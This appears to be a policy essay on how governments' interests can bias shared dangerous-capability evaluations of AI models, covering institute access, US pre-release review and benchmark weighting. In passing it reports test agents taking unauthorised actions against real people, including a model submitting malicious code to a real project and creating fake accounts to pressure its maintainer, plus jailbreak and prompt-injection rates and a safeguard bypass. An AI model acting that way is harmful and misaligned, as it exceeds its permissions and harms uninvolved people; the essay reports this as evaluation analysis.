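# Keeping Shared Assessments of Dangerous AI Capabilities Credible When Governments Have Stakes in the Results

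## Shared assessments and what governments stand to gain or lose

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone make a chemical weapon. AI companies run these tests on their own models. Since late 2023, governments have also run them through specialised institutes, some of which now test models together or use common methods. The same governments want their own countries' AI companies to prosper, so readers abroad have to judge both what the model can do and whether the government behind the test influenced the published result.

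### What a test involves

To test hacking ability, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) builds simulated computer networks and has AI models attack them. Each model runs as an agent, meaning that software lets it issue commands, read the responses and choose its next move. A real intrusion takes a long chain of such moves, so the testers measure how much of the chain the model completes. In early 2026, UK AISI tested seven language models on two of these networks. That spring it found a significant improvement in Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and soon afterwards OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the simulated attacks from beginning to end.

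A model's score depends partly on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out the most the model can do through prompts, tools, time and settings. A weak effort will give a strong model a low score. UK AISI has found that raising the cap on an agent's computing power changes the capability being measured. Testers who want a realistic answer also have to equip the model as an attacker would, which is risky. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which UK AISI gave agents internet access and a few of them used it against real people and organisations. The institute then paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its work only around the start of October 2026. Few governments have the staff for this kind of testing or are willing to take the risk, so the rest will have to trust other people's results.

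A capability score also doesn't fully describe the product that people can buy. Released models have safeguards (refusals, filters and monitoring) that stop them from helping with harmful tasks, so a model may hack very well in a laboratory but refuse to do so for an ordinary customer.

In 2024 AISI argued that governments should test for dangerous capabilities themselves because state bodies have a unique ability to bring national-security information into the testing. That seems right, but it also makes the results harder for outsiders to check, since this is the information governments are least likely to publish.

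### How an assessment comes to be shared

An assessment is shared when more than one government helps produce it or uses it. The most direct way is for institutes to test the same model together. The British and American institutes agreed to do this in April 2024, and by the end of that year they had jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In 2026 they published a joint assessment of the hacking ability of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

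Institutes can also pool their methods and then test separately. Several national institutes, including the American one, already use Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software. In July 2026 a group of ten institutes finished its first common guidance, which covers how to choose benchmarks, set up a model, score its output and approach elicitation. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the purpose as making evaluations easier to compare. Pooled methods matter because two institutes that set up the same model differently can get different scores even when both act in good faith.

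The remaining way is for one government to use another's result to make its own decision, for which it stays responsible. Regulators call this reliance. In AI it looks informal so far. The UK government says UK AISI's findings feed into its day-to-day dealings with "international counterparts", which could mean anything from a formal briefing to a phone call.

### The institutes and their Network

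Britain and the United States announced the first government testing institutes at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Britain's institute, UK AISI, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it answers to ministers. It changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025, which signalled a focus on national security, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements*.

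The American centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is in the Department of Commerce. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The news site MeriTalk quoted him as promising that it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation".

The centre has since changed its name again. It is still part of NIST, whose official page now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. UK AISI used the new name on 12 October 2026 in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). NIST gives no date or reason for the change, but it was probably because of an order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", which the White House announced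 in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order applied to every federal department and agency, though some were still using "AI" in December, as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The centre's assessments from the summer of 2026 carry the name CAISI.

The ten institutes that wrote the common guidance make up the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). TIME traced it to an announcement by Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The United States chaired its first meeting, in San Francisco that November (NIST, *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, 2024). Its members, unchanged as of July 2026, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan,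 Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, although Chinese companies make several of the models that members test.

The group was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Britain became its coordinator when the name changed, and a press release from UK AISI's parent department (DSIT, 2025) described the Network's mission as making trust "the foundation of progress". Members said the new name reflected a "re-focus" on the science behind evaluation, a reason repeated in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. That may be the whole explanation, since the Network mostly works on measurement, but it is hard to believe that politics played no part. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) points out that the British institute, the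 American institute and then the Network all dropped "safety" from their names within a year.

### Four ways to want a different answer

The American centre's mandate makes the government's stake in test results unusually clear. The tasks NIST lists for it include evaluating "U.S. and adversary" systems, representing US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies", and helping to secure US dominance of international standards. So the office that tests American models and their rivals also defends the American ones against foreign regulators. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (February 2026), the centre promised that within the Network it would "advocate for U.S. interests" and for "gold-standard measurement science". UK AISI's account of the same round of talks does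 not mention British interests.

The administration also planned in October 2026 to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report by The Information. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. That is an ordinary reason for a reorganisation, but the move would still bring the people who run the tests closer to the people with a policy to defend.

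People with a stake in the result may want to soften a finding about a model from their own country. A public statement that the model is good at breaking into networks gives foreign governments grounds to restrict it and legislators at home grounds to regulate its maker. The United States also has a policy of exporting its AI technology to allies, from chips to models, and buyers may hesitate over a model that carries a public warning.

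Governments may just as well want to inflate the results, since a record score is good news for a country in an AI race. A January 2025 order (Federal Register, 2025) makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and the government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes a race in which whoever builds the largest ecosystem will set the world's standards.

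Softening the results for a rival's model makes it look behind, which reassures investors and gives undecided countries a reason to buy elsewhere. Inflating them makes it look dangerous, which strengthens the case for banning it from government computers, tightening export controls or spending more at home. NIST's mandate includes looking for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems. This is a legitimate task, but finding either would also serve the US government's interests.

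All this is harder to guard against because one usually can't predict which way a given government will lean. A high hacking score is both a warning and a sign of technical lead, and which matters more depends on who is reading and what the government is trying to do at the time. UK AISI estimated in 2026 that two recent Chinese open-weight models (models whose parameters are public, so anyone can run and test them) performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Even within one government, an official arguing for tighter export controls might prefer the smaller gap, while a colleague trying to persuade an ally to buy American might prefer the larger one.

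Britain's position is different. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), think UK AISI could act as an "honest broker" because it belongs to neither AI superpower. This view has some merit, but they also point out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. That gives it a motive to go easy on them. The British government also has a stake in the institute's reputation, since one stated aim of publishing its test results is to highlight its "world-leading" work.

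None of this proves that anyone has altered a finding. There is also a good argument that governments need accurate results more than flattering ones, because they have their own networks to defend, and a ministry that deceives itself about what a model can do will suffer for the mistake. But that is a stronger reason to trust the measurement than the published text, since a government can keep the accurate number private and release a vaguer one.

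### Where pressure can enter

A finding passes through several hands before anyone abroad reads it, and a government can lean on it at four points.

One is access, because an institute cannot report on a model it never gets to test, or report in time on one it receives late. In September 2026, the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews.

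The choice of tests is another. Someone picks the tasks, tools, time limit and comparison models, and each choice can raise or lower a score while every number in the report stays true. This makes it the least noticeable of the four.

Joint judgement is needed when two or more institutes have to agree on what their results mean. Even with identical scores, they may disagree over whether a gap is "small", or whether a failed run reflects a weak model or a badly built test. The more powerful partner's wording may prevail.

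The last stage is publication, where officials decide what to release, when, and in what words. They can have honest reasons for secrecy here. Canada's institute has argued for maximum transparency with "selective disclosure", which means withholding material that could help an attacker or leak into a model's training, such as datasets on weapons or hacking. But outside readers cannot easily tell whether something was left out for these reasons or to avoid embarrassment.

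### What a sceptical government could check

A government that suspects an institute's motives may reject its assessment even if it is accurate, and an inaccurate assessment may be widely believed. An assessment is credible here if a sceptical foreign government could check that the tests were fair, that nobody altered the result, and that any disagreement would have been visible.

A test is fair if the home and foreign models faced the same tasks with the same tools and the same elicitation effort. Checking this takes a detailed account of the method or, better, the chance to rerun the test. To check that nobody altered the result, outsiders need a way to compare the published text with what the testers first recorded. Visible disagreement is the least obvious of the three and probably the one that governments most often neglect. A unanimous joint finding is strong evidence if a dissenting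 institute could have published its dissent and very weak evidence if it could not, but readers can't tell from the finding alone which was the case.

The Network's consensus of early 2026 partly meets the fairness check. Its members agreed that evaluators should explain their methods and choices fully enough for others to reproduce the results, describe each evaluation separately, including the elicitation used, and state their uncertainty. None of the eight areas of agreement covers who may edit a finding or what happens when members disagree about one.

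Other fields have worked on those two problems for decades. Scientists write the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, to summarize what research has established about the climate. Governments approve each report's Summary for Policymakers line by line, so countries with opposed interests must agree on its wording with the scientists present.

Medicines regulators inspect drug factories, but they often use a foreign regulator's inspection instead of sending their own people. They do this through reliance or under a mutual recognition agreement, a treaty-level arrangement in which regulators accept each other's inspections within a stated scope.

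## Who decides which institutes may test a model

A closed model runs on its developer's servers, so no institute can test it before release unless the developer agrees. In Britain and the United States these arrangements are voluntary. The lawyer Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that Anthropic and OpenAI both reported on their arrangements with UK AISI and CAISI on 6 October 2025. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

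### What a developer hands over

A cooperative developer gives an institute far more access than customers get. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, lists what Anthropic said it had given government researchers by September 2025: systems at several stages of development, configurations the public never sees, internal security information, early versions of the safeguards, and data from the classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and block harmful ones. The researchers tried to get past these defences, and Anthropic changed some of the defences as a result. A test after release can still find a flaw, but by then customers, and perhaps attackers, already have the product.

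Hacking tests also need a version with the safeguards off, which is what UK AISI used in July 2026.

The version an institute receives also affects its results. UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview before its release and then received a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in development. AISI reported that the newer checkpoint did better and was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks. If Anthropic had shared only the first version, the published result would have been accurate for that version but would have understated the model's ability.

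Developers can also lend staff and computing power. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the US government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. It said its technical staff would work beside the government's testers, and it promised "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Anthropic made these commitments only to the United States.

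The developer can refuse any of this without giving a reason. Since June 2026 the US government has had a say as well.

### The United States goes to the front of the queue

In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The decision alarmed officials in Washington. By early May some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block their release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), which cited the New York Times.

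President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that asks developers to submit certain advanced models for a voluntary review 30 days before public release. The White House intended to use the time to find and fix security weaknesses, according to a law firm's summary, Mondaq's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*. The review period was reportedly 90 days until companies lobbied against it (Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) gives both figures). The order also rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance" or permit scheme, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

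Under this order, foreign testers get access after the US government. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI, describes an exclusive preview for the US government before any other "trusted partner", and a classified threshold that determines which models qualify.

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government took the much more forceful step of issuing an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners. Both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not immediately check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government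 directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

UK AISI helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but Britain did not get an exemption from the US controls. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that Downing Street asked for one and that a source close to the president told The Telegraph there was "zero chance". The United States lifted the controls on 30 June. It had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

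By mid-July the White House was also deciding which organisations could join Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted programmes, according to CNBC reporting cited in Constantin (2026), *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. A company that has had to withdraw two products in one evening will probably feel pressure to comply with the next request, even if it is voluntary.

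### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The June order also called for a testing framework, which the White House finished at the start of August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes cybersecurity tests, voluntary for companies, that measure a model's offensive abilities before release.

Outsiders know little else about the framework. Officials went through the document with companies on 4 August, but the White House did not plan to publish it and would give details only to participants, leaving US allies uncertain about its contents, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). A second Axios story that day, *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but not open models, and that it does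 not clearly define "state-of-the-art". A week later, the evaluation standards were still classified and the White House had announced no agreements with developers, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since institutes have good reason to keep their hacking tasks private. But the government could publish who sees a model, in what order and for how long without revealing the tasks, and foreign institutes need this information. The secrecy may also weaken the scheme at home. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported industry concern that companies left out of the briefings would not volunteer because they knew too little about the scheme.

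Anthropic and OpenAI both disliked the government's case-by-case decisions and pressed it in June to codify a review process, according to another Axios report, *Scoop: Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026).

### September and October 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving UK AISI access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Anthropic had given access to similar US organisations, and that the institute had never before missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

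At that point the decision could have been Anthropic's own. A few weeks earlier, UK AISI had reported that its test agents had targeted real people. It counted 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Anthropic then paused some outside hacking evaluations, so it had a plausible safety reason to hold back the next model. The restriction of Mythos 5.1 to US organisations was a weaker explanation because, as Ticong noticed, UK AISI had tested Mythos 5 despite a similar restriction.

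A more likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office responsible for cybersecurity policy, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, though neither company would comment. The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before Politico's report, and *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute would not get those either.

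A senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official also said the United States went first "because they're American companies", and that it had done so with every new frontier model. If so, going first doesn't necessarily shut partners out, since UK AISI tested both Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra before their release. But partners can test a model before launch only if the US review finishes early enough to leave them time.

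Britain's public response was mild. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it had not had access to Anthropic's model, while the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied Washington privately. On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays the newspaper's account that the institute had regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

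That report came from one newspaper, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) noted that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it. The reported change was also modest. Developers could share models with Britain without upsetting the administration, but they were not obliged to, and Washington could presumably change its mind again.

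The best evidence that the reversal was real came on 2 December, when UK AISI published results from its pre-release testing in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The models tested included Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic had announced on 9 November. AISI had a pre-release version with the safeguards off, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). So within about four weeks of the reported reversal, AISI again had the kind of access it had lost in September.

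### The case for letting the United States go first

The United States has a good security argument for testing models first. A model that is very good at finding software flaws will find them in American government networks, power companies and banks, and the people who run those systems need time to patch them. Every additional group that handles a version without safeguards also adds some risk. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) linked the request to White House concern about the cybersecurity risks of increasingly capable models.

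The July incident at UK AISI supports this. In the worst part of the incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, according to AISI's October investigation (AISI, 2026). The incident caused no real-world harm, but an American official reading about it in August could reasonably have wanted the British to wait.

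The argument is weaker as a reason for keeping partners out until after launch. British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones, so Britain also needs the warning early. Mythos 5.1 also shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, which is generally available. Once Fable 5.1 was on sale, foreign attackers could start trying to get round its safeguards, while Britain's official testers still could not examine Mythos 5.1, the version without them.

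The first reviewer can also ask for changes before anyone else reviews the model. The clearest public example is the June episode, although that review came after launch. It began when the government learned that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic thought the finding was minor and reported that every model it tried, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. It still worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

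UK AISI and others had tested the old safeguards before launch, so by 1 July those findings no longer quite matched the product on sale. Their findings about the model's abilities should still have held, because Anthropic described a change to the classifier but not to the underlying model.

No similar change is known for Mythos 5.1 or the models of 22 September, but because the framework is secret, one might never become known. A developer could easily give both governments the same numbered version of a model, or tell the second one what had changed since the first one saw it. Then if the two institutes' results differed, they would at least know whether they had tested the same version.

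### Anyone can test an open model

Outside testers can assess open-weight models without the developer's permission and remove the safeguards themselves. The British and American institutes did not need the Chinese developer's permission for their joint assessment of Kimi K3. The US framework does not cover open models, so it does not let any American agency test them first.

After release, anyone with an account can also test a closed model, but only under the developer's terms of use and with safeguards that hide much of what the model can do.

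As a result, the published record covers countries unevenly. Most of the leading American models are closed, while many of the strongest Chinese ones are open. Any government can quickly publish an alarming result about a Chinese open model, but a comparable result about an American closed model appears only if its developer cooperates and the US government doesn't object. A reader who counted published warnings might conclude that Chinese models are more dangerous, when part of the difference comes from which models governments were free to test.

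The imbalance also works against the United States. If CAISI exaggerates what a Chinese open model can do, a laboratory in Beijing can rerun the test and report the error. Nobody abroad can check a flattering American finding about Mythos 5.1 in this way. A sceptical government therefore has better grounds for believing CAISI about models from America's rivals than about American ones.

A developer's nationality affects who can test its models only because of how companies choose to release them. Outsiders can test OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models as freely as they can test Kimi. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights, foreign institutes would need permission from companies in a country outside the Network.

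### Legal powers to demand access

The obvious remedy is a legal right to test, and the European Union has gone furthest towards one. Its 2024 AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose models on the EU market. If these are not enough to judge whether a company is complying, or if the Office wants to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole Union, it can evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can require access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code, and appoint independent experts to do the testing.

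A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require it to restrict the model or take it off the European market. Under the Act, the Commission could enforce these rules with fines from 2 August 2026, only a month before Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from Britain.

It probably would not have given the EU access to that model either. The Act covers models on the EU market, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations. The Office might have gained access to the underlying model through Fable 5.1, if Fable 5.1 was on sale in Europe. The power also mainly suits investigations of models already on sale and is not a standing right to test every new model before launch, so the EU could still learn about a problem after its citizens had.

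The June directive barred all foreign nationals, and a similar order could force an American company to choose between paying a European fine and breaching US export controls. The company would almost certainly obey the US order. The EU could then keep the model out of Europe, as a medicines regulator can keep out drugs from a factory it may not inspect, but it still wouldn't have a test result.

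Britain has no equivalent power and did not seem to be seeking one that October. According to Butcher, the amendments Narayan was preparing to announce would make operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related breaches. Anthropic has said the US government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent and fair statutory process. Such a power would strengthen American agencies, but it would help a foreign institute only if Congress included one in the law.

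### The call for mandatory testing

On 22 September 2026 the Dutch government published a statement by the European Commission and leaders and ministers of 21 countries, calling for mandatory testing of advanced models before release. The signatories also asked that qualified outside experts assess the models, with enough access to judge the risks. They said governments should set common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region can get an evaluation they trust. They want UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when a model crosses an agreed threshold (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

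A body like that could address the problem that the EU's power leaves unsolved, because its access would not depend on one country's goodwill. But it would need the cooperation of the governments that can order their companies to hold models back, and those governments did not sign. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India are all missing, and four of them (the United States, Britain, France and Japan) are among the Network's ten members. The signatories include the German chancellor, the Canadian prime minister, the president of the European Commission and the prime ministers of Norway, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore.

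The American absence is unsurprising, since President Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves. Britain's is harder to explain, because Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Burnham met Trump in New York on the day the statement came out, while Washington was still keeping new models from UK AISI. That may have discouraged Britain from signing, though this is a guess.

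## How the choice of tests and settings moves a score

An institute's choice of tests and settings can tilt the result even when it has full access to the model and reports every number accurately. CAISI's evaluations of Chinese open-weight models are the best case to examine, because CAISI publishes its scores test by test and outsiders can run the models too.

### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

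In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), some of them public and others that CAISI had built with universities and federal agencies. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

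In that report's security tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's refusals, the DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

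In December 2025 CAISI published scores on eight benchmarks for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It rated Kimi the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release but "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1. The two models tied at 40% on one of the two hacking benchmarks, Cybench. On the other, CVE-Bench, Kimi scored 50.5% and V3.1 scored 36.7%, a gap that many readers would consider more than modest.

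In an evaluation published on 1 May, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains (hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics). It put V4 about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own technical report used different benchmarks, on which V4 looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. The choice of tests therefore probably changed the estimated gap by several months, though differences in how the two sides ran the model may account for some of that.

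### One number from many tests

CAISI combines its scores with a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams where nobody knows in advance how able the students are or how hard the questions are. It treats each AI model as a student and each task as a question. A model has an ability θ, a task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

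p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model's odds of solving a task, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), where p is its probability of success, θ is its ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If ability equals difficulty, p is one half. When two models try the same task, δ cancels, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit a large grid of results, which covered 16 benchmarks and 35 models in the V4 evaluation. It reports ability on a scale like a chess rating, where every 200 points triples the odds of success.

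GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800, a difference of 460 points. If the odds of solving a task triple for every 200 points, GPT-5.5's odds are 3^2.3, or about 12.5, times V4's. CAISI later described the scale as a tenfold increase for every 400 points, which gives about 14 times. If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 solves it about 93% of the time with either ratio.

The same 460-point gap produces a much smaller difference in success rates on easy tasks. GPT-5.5 should succeed about 99% of the time on tasks where V4 succeeds 90% of the time, and about 60% of the time on tasks where V4 succeeds 10% of the time. A benchmark that is easy for both models therefore can't show a large gap, even if there is one.

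The formula also assumes that one model's lead over another is the same in every subject, and that every task is equally good at separating strong models from weak ones. CAISI chose this version because it was simple and predicted results well. There is some reason for caution about the method itself, though. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that the standard tools were built for human exams, while AI benchmarks have far more questions, far fewer test-takers (35 models in this case) and abilities that may bunch together.

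### The mix of subjects

The V4 scores vary a lot by subject. These are CAISI's figures, in percent of tasks solved:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking puzzles | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | fixing real software faults | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench | rewriting tools in another programming language | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
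| FrontierScience | olympiad and doctoral-level science | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | abstract visual puzzles | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | school competition mathematics | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | school competition mathematics | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | school competition mathematics | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
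| Combined score | | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

In mathematics, V4 scores within three points of GPT-5.5 and ties it on one test. In hacking, V4 solves 32% of the tasks, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. V4 also beats Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests, yet its combined score is 199 points lower.

Simple averages, a rough stand-in for CAISI's fitted score, show how much the weighting matters. If all nine benchmarks count equally, GPT-5.5 leads V4 by about 14 points. If the five domains count equally, as they do in CAISI's method, the lead grows to 20. Without hacking and abstract reasoning, the lead shrinks to about 9.

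Weighting each domain equally is sensible, because otherwise three easy mathematics tests would outweigh the one hacking test. But it also makes ARC-AGI-2 count for a fifth of the total in this table, and each mathematics test for a fifteenth. These weights depend on someone's decision to count abstract reasoning as a domain but not, say, writing or translation.

The table also fits poorly with the assumption of a uniform lead. GPT-5.5's odds of success are about five times V4's on the hacking test but only 1.3 times on FrontierScience. A benchmark that pools easy and hard tasks will show a smaller ratio than the formula gives for a single task, so neither ratio has to reach 12 even if the lead is uniform. Still, it's hard to see how one fixed lead could produce two ratios this far apart.

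The hacking figure for V4 is also partly an estimate, because CAISI ran V4 on only some of the CTF-Archive tasks and used the statistical model to fill in the rest. The row with the widest gap in the table therefore has the least direct evidence.

The mix changed again two months later in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers an open-weight model that the Beijing company released in June. CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2, and with it the abstract-reasoning domain, and added a hacking benchmark called ExploitBench. It found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. That would suggest China's lag had shrunk from eight months to six, but part of the difference may come from dropping a test on which V4 had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points. The report gives no reason for changing the mix.

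For anyone worried about a dangerous capability, a model's average score matters less than its score on the relevant tests. A ministry protecting a power grid from hackers, for example, doesn't need to know how well a model does school mathematics.

### The models in the comparison

The September 2025 headline compared the best American model with the best DeepSeek model. The result changes if the American model is gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, which is the natural comparison for someone choosing a model to run on their own servers. In the scores CAISI published that December, DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks and Kimi K2 Thinking beat it on seven. The exceptions were in hacking, where gpt-oss beat both models on Cybench and also beat V3.1 on CVE-Bench.

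Both comparisons are fair, but they serve different purposes. Comparing each country's best model shows which country has the strongest one, and CAISI's mandate covers that. A foreign company deciding whether to build on a Chinese or an American open model would want the other comparison, and the headline would have misled it.

The choice affects cost comparisons even more. In September 2025 CAISI found that one American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less on average. When it evaluated DeepSeek's V4, CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, the unit of text by which developers bill. That left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and the differences ranged from 53% less to 41% more.

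That rule makes it almost impossible to find that V4 is many times cheaper, because CAISI had already removed the expensive models. UK AISI instead compared V4 with Opus 4.5, its closest match on short hacking tasks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), tasks that both models solved reliably cost $12.50 each with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with V4 at advertised prices, a factor of about 45. CAISI deserves credit for publishing that the Chinese model was more cost-efficient, because this was not the message its department had wanted a few months earlier.

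### Prompts, budgets and scaffolds

Elicitation can change a score by more than the gap between models that a test is meant to measure. For the mathematics tests, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a short prompt recommended by Z.ai, which asked the model to give its explanation, exact answer and confidence in a fixed format. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without the prompt. With it, the model came within 1.4 points of GPT-5.5 on all three tests. A tester who had not looked up Z.ai's advice would therefore have reported a clear Chinese lag in mathematics based on genuine scores.

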